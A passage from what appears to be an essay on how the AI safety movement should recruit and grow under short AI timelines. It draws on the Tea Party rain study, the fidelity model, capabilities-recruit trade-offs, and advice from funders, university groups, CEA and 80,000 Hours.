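An AI safety movement could reasonably hope for a similar surge of public concern, but it can't rely on one. A surge might also come too late for anyone to train the experts that governments would then want. That is a reason to have some capable people ready early, even if nobody tries to make the field much larger.

### What dry weather did for the Tea Party

It is hard to tell how much mass participation in environmentalism changed policy, because a wider change in opinion may have driven both the participation and the policy. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather to separate the effect of protests from that of wider opinion.

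The Tea Party was a conservative movement that formed in early 2009 to oppose the US government's response to the financial crisis. It held its first large national protests on 15 April, the tax filing deadline. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part, at rallies in 542 counties. Conservative areas would have both larger rallies and more Republican votes, so a simple comparison of large and small rallies would be misleading about the rallies' effect on votes.

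Rain allows a fairer comparison because it keeps some people at home whatever the politics of their county. Madestam and colleagues compared places that had similar chances of rain in April but different weather on the day of the protests, adjusting for region, population, income and earlier election results. In the 2008 elections, the counties where it later rained had voted much like the others, as expected if the rain was effectively random.

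| Outcome | Difference where it stayed dry | When |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at the rally | About twice as high | April 2009 |
| Conservative voting score of the local House member, out of 100 | 1.9–2.8 points higher | 2009 |
| Attendance at the next year's rally | About twice as high | April 2010 |
| Number of local organisers | 13% higher | July 2010 |
| People who strongly supported the Tea Party | About 6 percentage points higher | October 2010 |
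| Republican share of the House vote | About 1.6 percentage points higher | November 2010 |

Some effects on policy appeared within the year. By 2010, the difference in House members' scores had grown to 3–4 points, or about one extra conservative vote out of the 24 scored. Democratic members were 9 percentage points more likely to retire before the election if it had stayed dry on the day of the rallies. The number of Democratic votes hardly changed, so there was no sign that bigger rallies provoked a backlash at the polls.

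Each extra protester seems to have produced about 12 extra Republican votes, but the true number could plausibly be as low as four. The estimate also assumes that rain affected votes only by reducing attendance. But dry weather also increased local newspaper coverage, so some of the extra votes may have come from people who read about the protests but never met a protester.

To check whether their results were a coincidence, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with the weather from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008. Only 1% of those days gave an effect on attendance as large as the effect found for the actual rally day. For the Republican vote share, 9% did, so the evidence that rallies changed votes is weaker than the evidence that rain kept people at home. The figure for all the outcomes together was about 3%, which makes a coincidence fairly unlikely.

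The rallies also built lasting capacity. Every 100 extra protesters led to about nine extra local organisers the following year. Interviews by other researchers suggest this happened because people who had never met before the protests then founded local groups together. Fast mobilisation can therefore itself build capacity, at least when newcomers need little training to start organising.

This is good evidence for a campaign that wants politicians to regulate AI or slow its development, but much weaker evidence for recruiting researchers. Anyone can attend a rally, and a politician can respond to its size without asking whether the protesters understand the details. A safety researcher has to find something true that other people have missed, and doubling the number of beginners doesn't double the number of experienced mentors.

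The Tea Party also had a major party to support and a national election a year and a half away. The United States held its midterm elections in November 2026, so the next regular congressional elections are in November 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to have taken over AI research by then. A campaign that accepts this forecast would have to rely on current politicians changing their votes, as some House members did in 2009.

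The study also does not compare fast growth with slow growth. The Tea Party was growing quickly nearly everywhere, and the weather only made its first rallies larger in some places than in others.

### Whether fast growth distorts ideas

Another reason the Centre for Effective Altruism was wary of rapid publicity was that ideas can lose detail as they pass from person to person. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) sets out this concern, using "fidelity" to mean how much of the detail survives. In the children's game of telephone, a whispered message usually becomes unrecognisable, whereas a forwarded email would arrive intact.

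Vaughan's main example was earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. MacAskill had written a 15-page philosophy paper on when this makes sense, including what would happen if someone else took the job. Newspaper headlines reduced the argument to advice such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." A headline like that can attract some people and put off others who would have liked the full argument.

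Vaughan judged a method of communication by how many ideas it can convey, how deeply it can explore them, whether it allows feedback and whether the setting encourages people to change their minds. A political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long conversation does well. The centre therefore avoided mass media and favoured methods such as conferences.

Fast growth can reduce fidelity even without the media, because newcomers teach other newcomers. If nobody leaves, one member in six has less than a year's experience in a movement that grows by 20% a year, and half do in a movement that doubles every year. A movement's ideas may also be unfinished. Conservative lawyers debated for decades how judges should interpret the constitution and abandoned several positions along the way. If they had won a mass following early, they might have found it harder to change their minds.

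*Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong* accepts most of Vaughan's reasoning but objects to staying off social media. People will discuss effective altruism there anyway, and if its organisations are absent, newcomers will get their first impression from critics or from supporters who have misunderstood it. An imperfect explanation from someone who knows the subject may be better than none.

A second objection is that selectivity can be an excuse for staying small. Todd explained the slowdown after 2015 partly as a deliberate choice to help existing members do more. That may well be true, but a movement that had failed to attract anyone new could say the same. To tell the difference, organisers would have to set a quality target in advance, such as the share of participants doing useful work two years later, and check whether selective programmes met it at a reasonable cost.

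The fidelity model is also more about how ideas are communicated than how fast a movement grows. American medical schools added ethics courses quickly without losing much detail, because a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, already existed. An online AI safety course with good readings and trained teachers could also grow a lot before the ideas became distorted.

Some misunderstandings do more harm than others. A donor with a crude idea of earning to give may still help a good charity, but an official who misunderstands a safety proposal could write a harmful rule. A movement with only a few years left can worry less about its ideas weakening over decades, but it should be more careful about first impressions among the few people who will make the important decisions, since there may be no time to correct them.

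### Recruits who speed up AI development

Cryonics suffered because scientists in neighbouring fields rejected it. AI safety has had almost the opposite problem, because people worried about AI helped create the industry that builds it. According to the New York Times' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic*, many of the three companies' backers feared advanced AI but wanted the power to shape it.

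A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that all three companies resulted, loosely speaking, from efforts to build a movement around existential risk, and that if the companies count, those efforts have probably done much more harm than good. Another commenter, replying to Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, went further and said that the AI safety community had created the race to build artificial general intelligence, "counterfactuals and uncertainties aside". But the counterfactuals are central to judging the movement's effect, since other people might have founded similar companies a year or two later.

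Asya Bergal, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker who wrote the post on capacity building, replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies should also credit it for the wider effort to prevent catastrophes. Bergal thinks that without either, AI would have arrived somewhat later, but the world would have used the extra time poorly and understood the danger less well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, similarly argued that the movement now has a long public record of taking these risks seriously, and that people turn to it when they want to know what to do. Habryka thought this might outweigh the harm from faster AI development, but also found it plausible that the overall effect had been negative.

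Nobody can observe what would have happened without the movement, so this disagreement is unlikely to be settled. Bergal's point about the future is easier to defend. So much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons that another training programme can hardly speed it up as much as the founding of DeepMind or OpenAI may have done.

The remaining worry is that some recruits will end up working on AI capabilities. Ryan Kidd of MATS addressed it in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*. A commenter on Bergal's post summarised one of the arguments, that an extra safety researcher matters more than an extra capabilities researcher because the safety field is much smaller. In the commenter's example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme added 500 people to each side, the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers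 would fall from 10:1 to 7:1.

A better ratio doesn't help if AI also arrives sooner, so the lost time matters too. Suppose AI is three years away and progress is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers. One extra researcher among 10,000 then brings AI forward by 0.01% of three years, or about two and a half hours. A safety field of 1,000 people loses about 0.3 person-years of work as a result. A safety recruit who starts immediately adds three person-years, enough to offset ten capabilities recruits. With a two-year lag and the modest recruitment effect in the growth model, a safety recruit adds 1.1 person-years and offsets about four.

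Someone from MATS estimated more generously that one typical safety recruit probably offsets about 100 capabilities recruits, though they said ten wasn't unreasonable. The higher estimate could be right if computing power limits progress so much that extra researchers hardly speed it up. The disagreement matters little for MATS, which says eight of its alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. At that ratio, MATS would do much more good than harm even if a safety recruit offset only one capabilities recruit.

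These averages could miss the main danger, a recruit with an exceptional effect. If a founder brought AI forward by one year, the field would lose about 1,000 person-years, as much as 900 typical recruits would add with three years left and a two-year lag. Another commenter pointed out that safety research can also help companies build more capable products. A job title therefore doesn't always show whether someone is advancing safety or capabilities.

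Habryka would therefore judge programmes by where they send people. On this view, the worst lead people into places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power, while the best put them in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. This test would count against some jobs at AI companies, even if the work were called "safety". It seems more useful than a ratio for deciding which programmes to expand, although people will disagree about how strongly an employer's incentives affect its safety staff.

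### Growing on a forecast that fails

A movement can recruit quickly by telling people that transformative AI is about to arrive. If it doesn't arrive, critics will call the movement alarmist and politicians may stop listening, just when the movement has more time to make use of a good reputation.

The risk is large even for someone who believes the early forecasts. By the AI Futures Project's figures, a movement that promised Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027 would have about a 50% chance of being wrong. Careful wording offers only limited protection because people who repeat a forecast usually drop the range of dates first, as the misreading of *AI 2027* showed.

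Suppose, as an invented example, that a movement normally grows by 20% a year and that announcing a date raises this to 30% for one year. The movement ends that year 8% larger than it would have been. If the prediction then fails and growth stops for three years, the movement ends up 37% smaller than it would have been without the announcement. If a 1% gain counts as much as a 1% loss, the announcement is worthwhile only if the chance of being wrong is below about 18%. A shorter pause would raise this limit, but the two years of decline after FTX's collapse suggest that a loss of trust can last for some time.

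A failed prediction also does more damage to a movement when its opponents are ready to exploit it. Keynesian economics lost its dominance in the 1970s partly because neoliberals had an alternative prepared. Many people blamed neoliberalism for the 2008 financial crisis, but it remained influential because no alternative was ready to replace it. Opponents of AI regulation already have an alternative, letting companies continue, and they would be quick to point out a prediction that missed its date.

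One commenter on Bergal's post expects much more funding for AI safety from people who have become rich through Anthropic. If AI progress stalled, their shares would probably lose value, and the movement could lose donors and credibility at the same time.

Keeping quiet about early forecasts is also risky. Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, and a movement that privately expected transformative AI by 2028 but spoke only of the distant future would lose trust if that forecast turned out to be right. It would also give people less reason to act in time. A safer message is that transformative AI could arrive within a few years or take much longer, and that the work is worth starting either way. This may attract fewer people at first, but those who join will have less reason to leave when a particular year passes without it.

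## What funders and organisers advise as timelines shorten

Funders and organisers have to choose next year's programmes before the forecasts settle. Their advice is useful evidence because they have watched many recruits succeed or fail. But many run or fund the programmes they recommend, and most gave their advice before November 2026, when several forecasts moved to 2027 or 2028.

### Moving researchers into recruitment

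In March 2026, Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving recommended that more people found AI safety recruitment and training organisations, or join them early. Bergal argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that many of the extra people being hired for research and policy jobs at larger safety organisations, such as METR, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, would do more good this way.

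Bergal has an interest in the answer because the capacity-building team, which has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, funds this kind of work. However, Bergal joined the funder in 2021 to work half-time on technical safety grants, and gave those up because recruitment and training seemed several times as valuable, perhaps ten times. Bergal thinks technical safety now offers better funding opportunities than it did then, and admits to having no rigorous way to compare it with recruitment and training.

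In Bergal's experience, writing and videos are risky because most reach hardly anyone, though a few reach a huge audience. Events and training programmes can change careers without being exceptionally good, so more people could run a useful one. Bergal suggests projects such as student retreats with working professionals, workshops for policymakers and journalists, and programmes for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area. The mid-career programmes fit short timelines best because experienced people need the least training.

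The recommendation depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a researcher leaves to start a training programme that takes six months to admit anyone, and each recruit then needs a year to become useful. If transformative AI is three years away, the researcher gives up three years of direct work. To make up for this, the programme must add about 2.7 equally good recruits a year who would not otherwise have joined. With ten years left, one every three or four years is enough. With two years left, the programme needs 16 a year, which would be exceptional for one founder. Less work is lost if the employer can replace the researcher with someone nearly as good, which is more likely for junior posts than senior ones.

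Bergal asked several people outside the capacity-building team for their views. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that the movement does too little capacity building, but put more emphasis on researchers spending part of their time on it. Greenblatt's version is easier to defend when time is short. A researcher who mentors one day a week loses a fifth of their output, but stays up to date with the research and doesn't have to build an organisation.

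Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought capacity building had left the field better off each year. He found it very unclear whether Redwood's approach or MATS's had done more for technical safety research. Asked about Bergal's main claim, he said he didn't know how many of the new hires could found a good organisation, but that those who could "should strongly consider doing so".

These endorsements are not fully independent. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. But Greenblatt and Shlegeris's support is more convincing because the work they recommended competes for researchers with Redwood, their own organisation.

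Some people who could start a programme may not dare to because, according to one commenter on Bergal's post, they worry that it isn't a real career and that they couldn't return to their old one. The commenter proposed that funders insure them by paying $2,000–5,000 a month for up to five years if the project failed and they couldn't find another decent job. This would cost at most $300,000 per person, and the commenter expected most people to need only a few months' support.

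### Whether AI will overtake the recruits

The most direct objection to Bergal came from a commenter who expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028. The commenter guessed that perhaps half the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will always be worse at research than AI systems. For that reason, the commenter would already spend less on the early stages of recruitment.

Another commenter replied that very little of the field's impact comes from research. They thought most of it comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what they could do about it, and some from building tools that help companies or governments cooperate. They also thought most alignment research, like most work in any field, was useless, so their reply will be less persuasive to people who value that research more. Someone else pointed out that newcomers who can't contribute to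 research may struggle to find mentors and collaborators, which would hold back the rest of their careers too.

The objection applies to only some recruits. In the 2025 count of the AI safety field, 600 of about 1,100 people did technical research. If newcomers split the same way and half of the technical ones fall behind, about 27% of all recruits are affected. That would make recruitment more expensive, but the case for it would still hold.

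Evidence from late 2026 strengthens the objection as it applies to research. If METR's time horizon for the best public models keeps growing at its recent rate, it will rise from 27 hours to about 270 in a year. That is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, longer than the ARENA bootcamp. However, models still do worse on open-ended research than on tasks with checkable answers.

If automated researchers outperform the best human ones in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, they will overtake experienced researchers as well as newcomers, so the objection applies to both. Zvi (2026) likewise wrote in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter, that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. If they did, the movement would mostly need people who can decide what the AI systems should work on and whether to trust the results. The original objector doubted that newcomers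 would help much even with this, because an AI agent could soon manage other agents better than someone who knows little about safety.

Policy and communications work is only somewhat safer from automation, because an AI that beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would also write better policy briefs. People will probably keep an advantage longest where it matters who is speaking, such as when a voter lobbies a politician or an engineer persuades a colleague. Such influence often depends on relationships, so newcomers who want it would have to start building them soon.

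### How university groups have adapted

University organisers faced this problem earlier than most because their recruits are young. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* came from a January 2025 workshop in Berkeley for organisers. It assumes that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs, and it cites Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast of 2027.

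The strategy is for groups to focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two to three years. Groups should run selective courses and small gatherings, and point technically skilled students who would need more than three years towards AI governance. Organisers who already do valuable research should not give it up to run more events.

It also recommends training successors and keeping good records, partly because timelines could be longer than expected and reviving a defunct group is much harder than handing over an active one. The advice on public campaigning is cautious. Groups with Open Philanthropy grants were not allowed to engage in politics or lobbying, so they could not do some of the work that needs the least training.

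Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 38% chance of arrival in 2025 or 2026. With both years nearly over, rescaling the probabilities for later years to total 100% gives a 19% chance for 2027 and moves the median to 2032. This calculation ignores what forecasters have learned since, including the evidence that led them to bring their dates forward in November, but it shows the risk of planning around one median. If beginners take two years to start useful work, a group that turned them away in January 2025 lost people who would be starting about now.

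One commenter thought the strategy overrated graduate students. The commenter argued that people with little experience of AI safety have often produced some of the best work, so undergraduates may be the better choice even with only two years left. The strategy's author found this encouraging because undergraduates are easier to involve.

Another commenter regretted much of the time they spent starting an AI safety club at university, because it kept them from building skills. They thought their direct work had done significantly more good than the club, and advised organisers to put their own careers first if they could have an impact sooner that way. This is one person's judgement, and people can see the results of their own research more easily than what former club members went on to do. The strategy also notes that the most impactful careers from these groups have often been the organisers'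 own, so running a club may help a career more than this commenter realised.

Later in 2025, the organisers of Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative decided to spend less time training new undergraduates, partly because of timelines and partly because students could soon learn the same skills elsewhere. They wanted to put their strongest people into research teams, with university staff as mentors. According to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, the initiative's introductory course had 16 groups of six to eight students in a year, and fewer than 20% of those students, at most about 25 people, became engaged members. Yet more than 90% of organisers and engaged members had taken the course.

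An organiser at the University of Chicago disagreed, arguing that giving students their first research experience could get them into a safety organisation about a year sooner, though the process would probably still take at least three years. They accepted that this is too slow if the earliest forecasts are right, but argued that university groups have much more leverage if transformative AI is more than five years away. They also said they gave short timelines a much lower probability than most organisers do, and suspected that this was why they kept finding arguments for the longer view.

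Georgia Tech's organisers replied that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with them had no technical research experience. They thought a first publication on AI safety would speed up a career more than learning the basics would. Each approach could suit different universities, since a group with fewer experienced students would gain more from teaching the basics.

### Two organisations, two directions

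In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that nearly all its new work would be about AI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still covered many others. Its two main reasons for the change were that AI companies might plausibly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and that there was still time to influence it before laws and norms were in place.

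80,000 Hours kept its old articles online but planned little or no new research into careers outside AI, and less work on building the effective altruism community. It also planned more headhunting, which can put an experienced person into a job within months. It admitted that this shift would leave other problems more neglected, and suggested that someone else could start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. If AI progress stalled, 80,000 Hours might also struggle to win back readers who had trusted it for broader advice.

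The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) chose to grow the wider movement. In *Stewardship*, Robinson and Howie (2025) committed it to promoting the principles of effective altruism rather than any one cause, although the board had been open to other directions when it was looking for a new chief executive. According to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum*, growth brings in more careers and donations and shows doubters that the movement survived the collapse of FTX.

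CEA increased its staff from 42 to 66 in 2025 and spent $21.8 million. It planned to accept slower growth in 2026 while it prepared its programmes for much faster growth from 2027. If its audience grew by 12.5% in 2026 instead of repeating the 22.5% of 2025, it would end the year about 8% smaller than it could have been. Growth of 30% a year from 2027 would close that gap around the middle of 2028. This plan makes sense if transformative AI arrives in the 2030s, but the benefits would probably come too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right. CEA's progress report gives no date for transformative AI.

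CEA acknowledged in *CEA is growing again* that growth carries risks and that its modelling has gaps. In *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) argued that CEA should be asking whether the movement still lives by its principles. hbesceli sees serious reasons to think that effective altruism has become more ideological and less concerned with the truth and, if so, faster growth would spread the wrong habits to more people.

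The name "effective altruism" has also become a political liability. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes attacks by the Trump administration, which accuses the movement of promoting AI "doom". *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the movement is entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. CEA has tried to improve the movement's reputation, but it ended 2025 with three communications staff instead of the seven it wanted. A campaign that needs votes from both American parties has good reason to recruit under a different name.

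### A movement for AI safety or a broader one

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposed choosing which type of movement to build based on how soon transformative AI might arrive. If it is less than ten years away, a movement devoted to AI safety looks better because it spends no effort on anything else. If it is more than thirty years away, effective altruism looks better because its members can change direction as they learn more and it has room for a wider range of skills. The contributor also thought effective altruism's growth might compound for longer, but ran out of time to work this out and wasn't sure.

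The growth records don't support the claim that the broader movement compounds faster than the AI safety field. The safety field has recently grown about as fast as CEA's audience and faster than the number of Giving What We Can pledgers, though these measures aren't directly comparable and news about AI caused some of the field's growth.

The argument about changing direction is stronger, though it doesn't clearly favour long timelines. Someone replied that the world will change faster if AI arrives soon, so being able to change direction quickly may matter more. In their example, only a year passes between the first conscious AI and the point where society fixes its values for good. A flexible movement could ask its members to drop everything and work on the problem. If society had a century, an ordinary academic field would have time to develop.

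The rule also doesn't help much with forecasts in between, such as Ord's median of 2038, about twelve years away, and Erdil's of 2045, about nineteen. *Monday AI Radar 18* reports that Ord's 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. That range includes dates that suit each kind of movement, so his forecast alone can justify both.

MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, proposed a way to combine rapid growth with long-run capacity building. He wanted the effective altruism movement to take on problems of advanced AI that safety researchers mostly don't work on, such as whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, and how AI might distort public debate. He proposed that about 15% of the movement's members work mainly on new areas like these at first, rising to 30% or more. Some others in the movement thought it had done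 its job by drawing attention to AI and could now fade away, while others wanted to return to global health and animal welfare.

MacAskill expects AI to transform the world within about ten years but sees a reasonable chance that it will take longer. In his proposal, a typical university group member is 20 and needs three years to start contributing to AI safety, so someone who joined in 2025 would begin in 2028. That might be too late to help with alignment, but many other problems will still matter after people have either solved alignment or failed to. MacAskill therefore thought that universities had gone too far in replacing effective altruism groups with AI safety groups. The best counterargument he had heard was that AI safety groups could take advantage of a boom in interest that a more general group would miss.

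The calculation is a stronger argument now, because a 20-year-old who joins in December 2026 would start contributing at the end of 2029. But the new areas also need time to grow. MacAskill admits that they have few organisations to employ people, and compares them to work on AI takeover in about 2014. The AI safety field took roughly eleven years from that point to reach 1,100 full-time workers. Money and attention are easier to find today, so the new areas could grow faster, but they would have to grow several times as fast to be ready by 2030.

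A commenter warned against pushing people on to the next cause too quickly, because they would lose skills and influence that took years to build. MacAskill replied that the next two decades would probably bring more change than the last two centuries, so he would be very surprised if the movement's present priorities were still right. Both points favour moving newcomers first, since they have the least to lose.

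### When money stops being the main constraint

MacAskill also thought that improving the movement's culture, including how well it chooses what to work on, had become more valuable than growing the movement. Recruitment and fundraising usually take years to produce results, and the movement was about to receive a lot of money anyway.

That money is now closer to arriving. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complains that many of its newly rich employees support effective altruism or are at least curious about it. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Stan reports that in September Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive,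 predicted that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Most of it will probably go to other causes, but even 1% would be $400 million a year, more than twice what Bergal's team gave away in 2025.

A simple formula, which MacAskill borrows from economics, shows why this makes people scarcer:

good done = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

K is money, L is labour, and A is the movement's culture, institutions and knowledge. MacAskill thinks α is below 0.5 because the work depends more on people than on money. Suppose α is 0.4 and the movement's money increases tenfold while its labour stays the same. The movement then does only about 2.5 times as much good. An extra person becomes about 2.5 times as valuable and an extra dollar about a quarter as valuable, so a funder should be willing to pay ten times as much for the same recruit.

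Money is probably a poorer substitute for people than this formula implies. In a standard version where the two are harder to swap (with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), ten times the money does only 56% more good, and the sum worth paying for a recruit rises a hundredfold. These figures are illustrative, but by the same reasoning a training programme that looked expensive in 2022 could be a bargain in 2027. In *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions*, Sharp gives similar advice to philanthropy in general, urging funders with new AI wealth to increase the supply of skilled people. One of Bergal's commenters wanted the movement to start at once, because programmes take time to set up and the donations could arrive before the people to use them.

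The shortage of people may not last. MacAskill expects that once AI can do a job, an organisation will be able to buy as much of that labour as it can afford, without recruiting. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), he and Mia Taylor discuss why donors might spend on AI labour while AI is rapidly improving itself. Money would then become more valuable again. A two-year training programme that begins now could produce its first graduates just as donors start buying AI labour instead, which is another reason to prefer programmes that finish within months.

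The donations also depend on how AI companies fare. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and said their own guess would be higher, if anything. Chen suspects that several other big funders of AI safety have also invested heavily in AI, so their money could disappear at the same time.

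Another respondent thought this might not matter much, because a crash would probably mean that AI was progressing more slowly and the money was needed less urgently. That argument works for emergency research but not for growth. If AI stalls, a movement's recruits have more years to contribute, but the crash would force it to cut the programmes that train them. Donors who want to protect those programmes could sell some shares now and set aside several years' funding.

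### Advice to act within months

People who work on policy tend to give the most urgent advice. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, wrote in late 2024 that anyone who could help govern AI should be doing it "now or in the next few months" rather than preparing to have an impact several years later. Brundage also said the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Brundage concedes that the country is well behind that goal and asks people to focus on the measures that matter most.

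The missed deadline strengthens the case for speed because there is less time left to pass the same laws. It also weakens that case, because someone who ignored the advice in 2024 and took a two-year policy degree would be graduating now, with most of the work still to do.

*Best practices already exist* (2026), by the founder of the ML4Good bootcamps, argues that the main bottleneck is political will rather than research. It says one person at the campaign group ControlAI got Canadian members of parliament from several parties on record about superintelligence and prompted parliamentary hearings. It also reports that 39 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number doubles about every 5.5 months. If the handful was five, the number doubled about every 14 months on average over the whole period, so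 the faster rate can only be recent.

These successes needed few people and little training, which suits a short deadline. But the founder says competent government AI agencies exist because of a decade of recruitment and training, and that about 150 of ML4Good's 400 alumni now work in the field. The founder tells readers to discount this figure because founders have an obvious interest in reporting it. Even so, a campaign can get governments to listen within months, but they then need experts who may have taken years to train.

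*AI safety landscape and strategic gap* agrees that the field undervalues non-technical work that could pay off soon. Its suggestions include drafting model clauses for legislators and briefing regulators, which people with legal or government experience could start almost immediately. Jurkovic, who plans for AGI within about a year, goes furthest and wants most non-technical people in AI safety to work towards a pause or major slowdown.

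The advisers are less independent than they look. Bergal named MATS, CEA, BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours among the team's biggest grantees, and Georgia Tech's organisers thanked the same funder for its support. MacAskill thanked Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Ord and CEA's chief executive, among others, for their help with his proposal. People this closely connected could all make the same mistake about timelines. Their disagreements are therefore more informative than their agreement, and many of those disagreements stem from how much time each adviser expects a recruit to have.

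| Adviser | Assumed timeline | Recommended action | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergal | Any, though short timelines weaken the case for school programmes | Move many extra research and policy hires into recruitment and training | One person can bring in several others, often within a year |
| Commenter on Bergal's post | AI outperforms top experts by 2028 | Spend less on the early stages of recruitment | Half of newcomers may never catch up with AI in research |
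| *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* | Median of 2027 | Focus on people who can contribute within 2–3 years | AI will make human safety researchers largely obsolete |
| University of Chicago organiser | More than 5 years | Give beginners their first research experience | University groups have more leverage when there is more time |
| 80,000 Hours | AGI plausible by 2030 | Devote nearly all new work to AI | Laws and norms are not yet in place |
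| CEA | None given | Grow effective altruism, and faster from 2027 | More people and donations, and proof that the movement has recovered |
| MacAskill | Probably within 10 years | Improve the movement's culture and take on neglected AI problems | Money is coming, but knowledge of how to use it is scarce |
| Brundage | Within a few years of late 2024 | Work on AI policy now | Governments are already behind |
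| Jurkovic | About 1 year | Campaign for a pause or major slowdown | Slower work would finish too late |
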